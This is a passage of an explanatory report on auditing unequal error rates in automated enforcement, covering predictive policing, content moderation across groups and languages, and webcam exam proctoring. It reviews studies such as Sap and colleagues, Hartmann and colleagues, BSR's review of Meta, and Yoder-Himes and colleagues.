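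If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so it can stay uneven even though the areas are alike. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, 57% of patrols should have gone to the busier of two areas, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

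This model is deliberately simple, and real police forces have other information. But it generously assumes that officers record crime accurately wherever they go, and uneven patrols are still enough to cause the runaway effect.

Innocent people who are checked more often are more likely to be falsely flagged. If each check wrongly flags 1% of innocent people and the mistakes are independent, someone checked once a year has a 1% chance of a false flag that year, while someone checked ten times has almost a 10% chance. Auditors who measured only the error rate per check would miss this difference, so they should also count how often each group is checked.

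Ensign and colleagues' remedy gives each discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be in that area. If police spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in another, a crime they find in the second should count nine times as much as one they find in the first. With this correction, their model learned the true crime rates. Sending officers to areas at random would also have let the model learn them.

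### When the theorems are a good defense

An institution that calls its unequal error rates mathematically unavoidable is also claiming that people in one group actually break the rule more often. The theorems can't support that claim, because they take the base rates as given. Chouldechova's identity holds whether the data record speeding tickets or actual speeding. To use it as a defense, an institution needs a measure of behavior that doesn't depend on its own enforcement, like the location data in the Florida study. It should also show that its scores are calibrated and about equally informative in each group.

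In the earlier example, base rates of 1% and 2% accounted for a twofold gap in false-positive rates. If the gap is fivefold, the flags must be less reliable in the second group or the system must catch a larger share of that group's violators, and the base rates don't explain either difference.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns. That is a reasonable answer to critics who treat every gap in error rates as proof of bias. But their argument holds only if the algorithm is accurate, and an institution can't show that from its own enforcement records alone.

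### What institutions do not observe

Selective labels make even the basic error rates hard to establish, especially the false-negative rate. In the exam example, the reviewers' findings from the flagged recordings were equally consistent with a monitor that missed 20% of cheats and one that missed 97%. The false-positive rate would differ much less, at 1% in the first case and 1.4% in the second.

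Statistical methods can narrow the range of possible answers. D'Amour discusses a method for randomized trials in which some officials see an AI system's advice and others do not. Such a trial can measure how much the advice changes the quality of the officials' decisions. It gives only upper and lower limits on how well the AI would decide alone, because the outcome is unknown in some of the cases that the AI would have decided differently. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that cases with the same recorded facts are alike whether or not their outcomes are known. This is a strong assumption in enforcement, because investigators usually choose cases that look suspicious, sometimes for reasons they never write down.

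An institution also cannot fix unequal error rates by equalizing them in its existing records. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, consider a lender that has held one group to a stricter standard. Its repayment records for that group come mostly from unusually strong applicants. Approval thresholds that accept the same share of each group's reliable payers in the records will therefore be too strict for that group's reliable payers among all applicants. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness falls on the same group as before. They found the same problem in data from the New York police's stop-and-frisk program.

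False-positive rates are uncertain for a different reason. Reviewers may be wrong about who is innocent. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people in each of two groups, and reviewers mistakenly confirm 10% of these flags in group A and 40% in group B. The official false-positive rates will be about 0.9% for group A and 0.6% for group B, because the wrongly confirmed flags are counted as correct. Group B will appear to be treated better, even though reviewers wrongly confirm more of the flags against its innocent members.

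Often the institution doesn't know who belongs to which group. MTikGuard's software detected each clip's language and then discarded the result. Subasi and Chudziak could compare languages only because they saved it. They had no data on the race or sex of the people in the clips and chose not to guess. Guessing tends to make disparities look smaller. If the true false-positive rates are 1% and 2% in two groups of equal size, and an auditor mistakenly assigns a random 20% of each group to the other, the rates will appear to be 1.2% and 1.8%.

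### Auditing cases at random

The most direct way to find false negatives is to investigate a random sample of the cases that the system did not flag. Suppose the testing company draws 10,000 of its 982,100 unflagged recordings and reviewers watch them all. If the monitor misses 20% of cheats, the reviewers should find about 20. If it misses 97%, they should find almost 3,000. Even a sample of 1,000 would easily tell these two possibilities apart.

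Each recording in the sample of 10,000 represents about 98 unflagged ones, so finding 20 cheats in the sample implies that the system missed about 2,000. Allowing for chance, the false-negative rate is probably between 13% and 28%. The company can make the estimate more precise by sampling more heavily from recordings that scored just below the threshold, as long as every recording has a known chance of selection. It must then weight the results to account for those chances, as in Ensign and colleagues' correction for patrols.

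Random audits subject people to investigation without any grounds for suspicion. They also depend on reviewers being able to recognize a violation. If reviewers can't tell whether a student used AI on an essay, selecting essays at random won't make their judgments more accurate.

### How many people an audit needs

A comparison between groups also needs enough people in each. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. For two false-positive rates, f₁ and f₂, and samples of equal size, the number of innocent people needed in each group is

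n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)².

The first number, 1.96, corresponds to 5% significance, so an audit of two groups with equal rates would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The second, 0.84, corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives a sample of about 2,300 innocent people per group for rates of 1% and 2%, and about 23,500 for rates of 0.1% and 0.2%.

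Only innocent people count towards these totals, but when violations are rare, that includes almost everyone sampled. Measuring false negatives then takes a much larger random sample, because only violators count. To detect the difference between a system missing 20% of violators in one group and 30% in the other, an auditor needs about 290 violators per group. If 1% of people break the rule, finding that many with a purely random sample means investigating about 29,000 people in each group.

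Differences in error rates are unreliable when the groups are too small, as in Subasi and Chudziak's audit. Their test set had 790 clips, but only the 200 safe ones could be used to calculate false-positive rates. MTikGuard wrongly flagged 9.9% of the safe Vietnamese clips and 8.7% of the English ones. The highest rate, 16.7%, was for clips whose language the software could not identify, 8 points above the rate for English. But MTikGuard flagged two of only 12 safe clips in that group, so flagging one more or one fewer would have changed the rate by about 8 points.

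The 8-point gap was not statistically significant, and Subasi and Chudziak calculated that their test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Singh and colleagues' formula calls for about 270 safe clips in each group. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the classifier treats the groups equally.

Combining characteristics makes groups even smaller. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict medical risks, 54 of 78 subgroups had fewer than 500 patients, and only 30 patients were both Black and uninsured. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a method for such cases that gives a range of plausible differences in how often a system flags each group. The range is wide when the group is small, so auditors are less likely to read too much into a few cases. A large platform could fairly easily collect 2,300 innocent users per group if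 it knew which group each user belonged to, but outside researchers usually have to use data that others have released.

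## Whose posts are wrongly removed, and who is left unprotected?

When online platforms moderate posts and comments, they can harm both users whose permitted posts they remove and people targeted by abuse they leave up. Researchers call these mistakes over-moderation and under-moderation, and measure them with the false-positive and false-negative rates, respectively. A single group can suffer from both. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) cites research in which software and users disproportionately flagged posts about personal experiences of racial discrimination. Black users may therefore lose posts about racism while racist posts stay up.

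A false-positive rate "for Black people" can mean the share of permitted posts by Black authors that a system flags, or the share of permitted posts about Black people that it flags, whoever wrote them. Most test collections record only whom a text is about. Other studies, such as the audit of the TikTok classifier, compare languages or dialects. These distinctions matter when a platform tries to correct unequal error rates. If it raises the threshold for removing posts in one dialect, it will remove fewer permitted posts by speakers of that dialect but also leave up more of the abuse they direct at one another.

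### African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) provided early evidence about whose posts are wrongly flagged. The researchers trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. It wrongly labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English. A second classifier, trained on a different collection, wrongly labeled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. The researchers inferred dialect from the words in each tweet, so these figures compare ways of writing rather than authors whose race was known. In a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race, the classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label African American authors' tweets offensive.

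Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had labeled most of the tweets offensive, including an even larger share of those in African American English. A classifier that usually predicted "offensive" therefore usually matched their labels, and its many mistakes on non-offensive tweets barely lowered its overall accuracy.

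The annotators' standard was doubtful too. Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect each tweet was in. Workers without that information judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The share fell to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The labels used to test a classifier can therefore depend on what annotators know about the author. The experiment doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct, and three quarters of the workers were white.

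Labels can also depend on what annotators believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked high scores on a scale of racist beliefs to a tendency to rate African American English as racist, while annotators' own race made no difference to their ratings of it. Labels may also fail to separate rudeness from attacks on a group. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues relabeled 2,030 memes for *Beyond Hate* (2026) and judged 13% to be rude but not intolerant and 6% to be intolerant but polite. Training one model on these separate labels instead of a single "hateful" label cut the difference between its false-negative and false-positive rates from 74 to 42 percentage points. They did not compare error rates between groups.

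### Five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from a vendor whose software scores each comment, and they set their own threshold for acting on the score. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four collections of English text with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples, and compared how the services handled text about eight groups.

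The table shows their results for two of the collections. HateXplain consists of short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. Each cell lists the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate.

| Service | HateXplain (explicit) | SBIC (implicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
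| Google Natural Language | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

Every service wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless posts in the first collection and missed a larger share of the hateful posts in the second. Hartmann and colleagues attribute much of this to the services' reliance on words that name groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". These words raise the score of harmless text, and hateful text that avoids them can go undetected.

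Hate is much rarer on a real platform than in SBIC. If 1% of posts were hateful and OpenAI's service had the same error rates as on SBIC, only about 5% of its flags would be correct, though ordinary posts are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the harmless examples in a hate-speech collection. Error rates also depend on the test used. Perspective wrongly flagged only 3.3% of harmless comments in Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself published.

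For individual groups, Hartmann and colleagues mostly report the area under the ROC curve rather than error rates. Their starkest figure for flags is for Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, many of them machine-generated. Only 200 of the sentences were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. They found that, across the services, moderation was excessive for text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

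To isolate the effect of a group's name, they also changed only that word in sentences such as "Being Christian is fun" and "Being Jewish is fun". Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores in every service, and the word "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people often lowered them. A lower score protects harmless posts about a group from removal, but it may also let hate against that group escape detection.

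Finally, two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives to see what had gone wrong. Counter-speech, which challenges hate and often quotes it, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up as much as 10%. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the false negatives. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often counter-speech is removed. Some of the measured errors were also disputes about what counts as hate. The two researchers disagreed with the original label, or were unsure about the case, for 11% to 24% of each service's false positives and 19% to 30% of its false negatives.

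### The same sentence about seven groups

Comparisons of error rates between groups can mislead when the groups' test sentences differ. Suppose a model wrongly flags half of the harmless sentences that use reclaimed slurs and 2% of other harmless sentences, whichever group they concern. If sentences with reclaimed slurs make up a fifth of the harmless test sentences about one group and none of those about another, the model's false-positive rate will be 11.6% for the first group and 2% for the second because of the test's composition.

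Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed this source of error with HateCheck, a public collection of short sentences written to test hate-speech detectors. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four recent language models from Chinese companies classified the sentences and gave reasons. On HateCheck as a whole, all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless sentences left alone) of at least 95%.

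Most of the differences in false positives shrank or disappeared when the sentences were matched across groups. In the full collection, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. With matched sentences, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

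The gap in missed hate persisted. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful sentences about women than for otherwise identical sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. For example, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but classified the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. Hy4 missed 30 sentence templates for women but not for every other group, and its stated reasons showed this contrast in 22 of them. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its decisions, but a human moderator who relied on them would see a different standard applied to women.

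Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, not a statistically significant change. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status and the model treated immigrants as unprotected.

Hartmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that moderation was most accurate for text about women. But their main comparison used different texts for each group, and the texts about women may have been easier to classify. They also tested different systems from Wang and Song. In their word-swapping experiment, group names raised the scores of harmless sentences, an effect that largely disappeared in the newer models Wang and Song tested. That could reflect real progress, but a higher score doesn't always lead to a flag,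 and no one has run both tests on the same systems.

Over-moderation may still affect some groups more than others. Matching shows whether changing the group's name changes the decision, so it has to leave out anything that only some groups say, including reclaimed slurs. If members of one group often use such words on a real platform, they will lose more permitted posts even if the model treats every matched sentence identically. HateCheck can't measure the size of that difference because its sentences don't come from users' actual posts. Wang and Song's false-positive comparison also uses only 96 harmless templates, compared with 325 hateful ones.

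### Whose sense of toxicity counts

The studies above assume a correct answer for each post. Chen and Lee ask whose judgment should decide. In their data, 16,221 Americans gave about 500,000 ratings of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, saying how toxic they found each comment and whether it should be removed. When judging the same comments, women wanted removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%). Asian respondents wanted it most often (39%), followed by Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) respondents. White respondents wanted it less often than all three groups.

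Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. Each comment was kept or removed based on the judgment of one randomly chosen team member who had rated it. This moderation reduced the average toxicity that women perceived in the remaining comments by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the team, but by only 12% when men made up 90%.

A moderation team that mirrored the US population narrowed most of the gaps, but Black and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users still benefited least. Across four realistic teams, the reduction was 9.3% to 11.4% for LGB users and 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users did as well as others only when about 40% of moderators were LGB. If a majority of five moderators had to agree, about 70% had to be LGB for LGB users to do as well as others, and about 60% had to be Black for Black users to do as well as white users. Proportional representation gives a small group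 few votes, so a majority can still overrule it on the comments its members find most toxic.

This under-protection differs from a false-negative rate because Chen and Lee don't assume that any group is right about what to remove. They also don't account for the harm to people whose comments are removed. A stricter team might protect readers better by removing comments that a platform's rules allow. The respondents were not professional moderators, and the comments were chosen to include many disputed ones, so the simulation can't predict a platform's actual removals. It does show that a classifier trained on majority votes can reproduce the majority's standards even if it makes no mistakes by those standards.

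### Error rates in eleven languages

Few tests measure both kinds of error outside English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences. The harmless examples in the study resemble hate, as when someone quotes a hateful remark to object to it, and the hateful examples contain no slurs or profanity. The table shows the share of harmless examples flagged, then the share of hateful ones missed.

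| System | English | German | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 31% / 83% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 50% / 33% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 31% / 16% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 65% / 6% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

In the Hindi column, the keyword list has no false positives, but only because its entries are in the Devanagari script and the test sentences, like much informal Hindi online, are in Latin letters. The list therefore gave Hindi speakers no protection, yet an audit that counted only false positives would rate them as the best treated group.

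Larger models did not solve the problem. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over nine of the languages, rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic, the area rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Individual native speakers achieved a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the sentences were not too ambiguous to judge.

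Sabadin and colleagues also argue that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers in two ways, because it flagged harmless sentences more often in Arabic than in any other language and missed hate more often than in any language except Hindi. The evidence is much stronger for the missed hate. Even if a system worked equally well in every language, its measured error rates would differ somewhat by chance. PolyGuard's highest and lowest false-positive rates were 12.3 percentage points apart, and Sabadin and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. The gap in missed hate was 39.3 points, compared with 12.7 expected by chance, and it was still larger than expected by chance when Hindi was excluded.

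The three authors work for or advise a company that sells a different kind of moderation system, though they did not test its products. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built mainly to screen requests to AI models, not to moderate hate speech. The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so the rates in the table don't estimate how many ordinary Arabic or German posts a platform would remove.

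### Meta's enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew

In the best-known review of how a platform enforces its rules in different languages, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine its conduct during the May 2021 crisis in Israel and Palestine. BSR interviewed staff and affected people and analyzed enforcement cases in Arabic and Hebrew. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022), published in September 2022, presents the results.

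BSR found that Meta over-enforced its rules in Arabic and under-enforced them in Hebrew. According to a passage quoted by the digital rights group SMEX, Meta's rate of detecting potentially violating content before users reported it was significantly higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. The Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* partly explains the difference: Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and its Arabic systems may have made more errors on the Palestinian dialect. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, quotes BSR as attributing the under-enforcement in Hebrew "largely" to the missing classifier.

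Because there was no Hebrew classifier, this kind of software could not wrongly flag people who posted in Hebrew, but it also could not protect the people targeted by hostile Hebrew posts. SMEX says these posts included calls for the slaughter of Palestinians. Palestinians could therefore have permitted Arabic posts removed and still be exposed to abuse in Hebrew.

Human review did not reliably make up for this. BSR reported, in passages quoted by The Intercept (2022), that Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect, and that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the surge in posts. Users whose posts were wrongly removed also accumulated "false" strikes, which reduced the visibility of their accounts. A per-post false-positive rate does not measure this harm, because one mistake can also limit the audience for a user's later, permitted posts.

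BSR's findings about dialects, strikes and the missing classifier are much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the difference in detection rates. That difference does not by itself prove that Meta made more mistakes in Arabic, since it could also reflect more violations or closer scrutiny.

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta committed to ten of them in full and four in part in its response, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022), and said it was still assessing six. It declined the remaining one, which Lawfare describes as a proposal to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should shape platforms' policies.

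### What platforms have to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Most countries require less, but the EU breakdown still leaves out some of the people most at risk. Arabic and Hindi, the languages in which Sabadin and colleagues' guard models missed the most hate, are not official EU languages. A single figure for English also can't show whether speakers of one dialect have more permitted posts removed than speakers of another.

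The Act does not specify which error rate to use, and the choice can change the ranking of languages. Suppose that in each of two languages, a platform removes 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them wrongly, and reports the share of removals it later reverses as its error rate. If half of the wrongly removed posts are restored on appeal in one language and a tenth in the other, the reported error rates will be 10% and 2%. The system will appear more accurate in the language whose speakers are less able to appeal. Even a perfect count would give only the share of removals that are wrong, which is 20% in both languages. It would not show what share of permitted posts the platform removes, or how much abuse it misses.

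Chance can also distort such rankings, so a report needs to give the number of cases behind each percentage. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated 20 languages that all had a true error rate of 10%, with 400 test cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

The Act also gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that this right did not cover moderation services from separate providers such as Jigsaw, even though other websites depend on their scores.

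Meta published a rough error figure in January 2025, when it announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and cut back automated enforcement. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. That implies a positive predictive value of 80% to 90%. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so it also implies at least hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals daily. Kaplan gave no breakdown by language or group, and the figure doesn't cover abuse that Meta missed.

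Under Meta's new policy, automated systems focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and fraud, and Meta generally waits for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. This should reduce wrongful removals, but it relies more on the people who see abuse, including its targets, to report it. Chen and Lee note concerns that the changes would weaken protection for vulnerable groups, and cite research that found a rise in hate speech on X after the platform relaxed moderation in 2022. If the same happened on Facebook, users could see more abuse even as the share of removals that are mistakes fell, because that share doesn't count posts Meta never examines.

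## Which students are falsely flagged for cheating?

Schools, universities and licensing bodies look for cheating with software that monitors test-takers by webcam and with text detectors, which estimate whether an AI model wrote an essay. In 2020, one widely used webcam monitor flagged students with darker skin far more often than other students, and in 2023 researchers found that text detectors wrongly flagged most of a set of English essays by Chinese students. The best text detectors now make far fewer mistakes, but researchers have mostly tested them on texts other than student essays and seldom compare results for first- and second-language writers.

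### From an undetected face to a priority score

Respondus Monitor checks whether a face is visible in the webcam video. This check uses face detection, which, unlike face recognition, doesn't identify the person. If the software finds no face, it records a "missing from frame" event, because a student who has turned away or left the desk may be consulting notes. That event counts towards the student's priority score, and the recordings with the highest scores appear at the top of the instructor's page.

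When the face detector misses an honest student who is sitting at the desk, its false negative becomes a false positive for cheating, because the monitor counts a missing face as a sign of cheating. A detector that misses darker faces more often will therefore move honest students with darker skin up the instructor's list.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students. The students took exams in four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in fall 2020. The researchers sorted them into three groups by skin tone, using the photograph each student took before the exam.

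| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four fifths of the difference in total flags between students with darker and lighter skin, which is consistent with the software having trouble finding darker faces. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to have a medium or high priority score. The differences remained significant in statistical tests based on ranks, which are less sensitive than averages to a few students with dozens of flags.

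Men and women had similar results overall. Women with darker skin had 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin, and Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that women with darker skin faced the greatest bias. There is little evidence that they fared worse than men with darker skin, though. The study had only 24 such women and 17 such men, and the software detected the women's faces for 78% of the exam and the men's for 81%.

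### Did the flags reflect cheating?

The students with darker skin might have cheated more, moved around more or had worse connections. To check, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They found no significant differences between groups in cheating, background noise or how often students covered their faces or left the picture. Connection problems were slightly more common for students with darker skin, but too rare to account for the gap. (Students with very slow connections often had no recording at all, so the study leaves them out.)

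Lighting may explain part of the disparity. Students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more likely to have a light behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect. Companies that sell exam-monitoring software suggest extra lighting for students with darker skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues object that students who get this advice learn just before an exam that the software treats them differently, and that the stress could lower their marks.

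The researchers saw signs of possible cheating in 12 of the recordings. Nine of these students were white and none was Black. Students with darker skin made up only about 11% of the class, so a group of 12 could easily include none of them by chance. The sample is too small to compare cheating rates, but it does not support the idea that students with darker skin were flagged more because they cheated more.

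The monitor had rated 8 of the 12 suspected cheats low priority. An instructor who reviewed only the medium and high ratings would have seen the other 4, a detection rate of 33%. In the whole class, 18% of students had a medium or high rating. If that share held for the 298 recordings, about 50 of the 286 students not suspected of cheating would also have been flagged, a false-positive rate of roughly 17%. Only about 7% of the flags would have been correct. With only 12 suspected cheats, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The researchers could judge only what the camera showed, and they counted doubtful cases as honest.

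The study covers one version of one product at one university. When two researchers independently rated the skin tone of 40 students on a six-point scale, they chose the same category only 47% of the time, so the study uses three broad groups. The study has no data on whether instructors punished anyone because of a flag. In university records, the software was never the main evidence in a reported case of cheating and was supporting evidence in three. But instructors told the researchers that they often relied on the flags to identify cheats and rarely reported such cases to the college.

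Many instructors may skip the video review that Respondus asks for. ProctorU, another monitoring company, found that only about 10% of faculty members watched the recordings of flagged students, according to the digital rights group EFF. ProctorU stopped selling fully automated monitoring in 2021.

### Matching faces in bar exams

Some exam-monitoring software also uses face recognition to check the student's identity. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the software used by American law schools and state bar associations in *Watching the watchers*. The most common product, ExamSoft's Examplify, compares the student's face with an earlier photograph before the exam starts and can repeat the check at intervals. It relies on face-api.js, a free, publicly available program, so the researchers could test that program on large collections of photographs.

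On average, it failed to match two pictures of the same person 11.5% of the time. The next table shows how often this happened to Black and white people in the three collections with enough people of each race.

| Photo collection | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II (government photographs) | 0.57% | 1.1% |
| LFWA+ (everyday photographs) | 23% | 22% |
| VGGFace2 (photographs from image searches) | 20% | 13% |

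The direction of the racial gap depends on which collection of photographs is used in the test. A vendor could truthfully report that its software made fewer errors for Black people in one test, while a critic could report the opposite result for the same software from another. A useful test would therefore need pictures from real exams, where the light changes and people turn their heads. The low error rates on MORPH-II also involved a trade-off, because the program accepted a photograph of the wrong person 21% of the time.

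Burgess and colleagues tested the program without observing any exams, so their figures don't measure how often students are falsely accused. They warn that a failed identity check could keep a student out of the exam or send the recording to a reviewer who already suspects the student. ExamSoft told US senators that students can proceed even if the check fails, though EFF says users have reported delays and other problems.

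### The California bar exam

In October 2020, 8,920 people completed California's bar exam at home. ExamSoft's software flagged 3,190 of them, or 36%. The state bar sent 432 notices of a suspected violation and by January 8, 2021 had upheld 47, with six still pending, according to the ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. Even if the bar upheld all six, 53 of the 3,190 people flagged, or 1.7%, would have a confirmed violation.

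The true share of correct flags may be higher, because the bar required "clear and convincing evidence" and some cheating may have gone unproven. Even if ten times as many flags had been correct, more than four out of five would still have been wrong.

The reasons listed in the notices included eyes out of the camera's view, no audible sound, and leaving the webcam's view outside a break. Some flags resulted from technical faults. According to EFF, many owners of Lenovo laptops were flagged because the software could not use the internal microphone. Applicants had to respond to the bar within ten days, without seeing the video.

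Other states used their flags very differently. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, or 0.25%, while California sent notices to 4.8%. I see no obvious reason why future lawyers in California would be 19 times as likely to cheat. ExamSoft let each jurisdiction decide what counted as a violation, and some may have ignored harmless behavior such as glancing off the screen. An applicant's risk of being accused therefore depended heavily on how officials handled the flags. California's bar says that staff reviewed the flagged videos first, but a lawyer who represented applicants told the ABA Journal that the bar had issued notices without human review to save time.

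None of these figures shows whether the false flags fell more often on applicants of a particular race or with a particular disability.

### Disabled students

Monitoring software may correctly detect what a disabled student does and still wrongly flag it as cheating. A student may look away from the screen because of a medical condition, leave for the bathroom, or make the repetitive movements known as stimming, which some autistic people use to calm themselves. A better camera or face detector will not remove these flags, because the student did move or look away.

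For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American students with official exam accommodations. The interviews suggest that worrying about the software misinterpreting their behavior made students self-conscious and left them less attention for the exam. Anxiety can also increase the fidgeting that they feared would look suspicious. The researchers cite press reports of one student whom a monitor ejected for using a zoom function, and of another whose exam started late because the system had no record of their accommodations.

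Sixteen interviews can't show how often monitors flag disabled students, but they do show a harm that a count of flags would miss. A student who spends the exam trying to sit still may lose marks without ever being flagged.

An institution could prevent some of these errors by telling the monitor, or at least the reviewer, about a student's accommodations. But students would then have to disclose a disability to avoid suspicion. EFF also reports that exam software has flagged people with diabetes who were told they couldn't avoid being flagged.

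### The case of Robin Pocornie

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about face detection in the monitoring software Proctorio. The software sometimes failed to find her face, showed messages such as "room too dark" and occasionally removed her from the exam. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the university thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation. Proctorio said an outside investigation had found nothing wrong with its software.

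In December 2022 the Institute considered it plausible that the software had discriminated against her. Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* reports that in its final ruling in October 2023, the Institute found that VU Amsterdam had not discriminated by using Proctorio but had discriminated in handling her complaint. The university had waited seven months before dealing with the complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). VU Amsterdam apologized.

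The ruling does not establish that Proctorio works equally well for everyone. It is hard to separate the effect of skin tone from that of a poor connection using one student's exams, but a comparison of hundreds of students, like the one in Louisville, can do so. A student has no access to such data, and the university did not have to produce it. Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute did not fault VU Amsterdam for failing to test the software for bias, because the university had relied on Proctorio's own information under the pressure of the pandemic.

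Proctorio told US senators that it had "not verified a single instance" in which monitoring was less accurate because of someone's skin tone. EFF cites a software researcher who found that the face detection model Proctorio used failed to detect Black faces more than half of the time. Neither statement shows how often Proctorio flagged honest students of each race.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that monitor students for prohibited behavior during tests as high-risk. Vendors of these systems must examine their data for possible biases, disclose how accurate the systems are and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act sets no maximum false-positive rate and does not require equal error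 rates across groups.

### Why human writing can look machine-made

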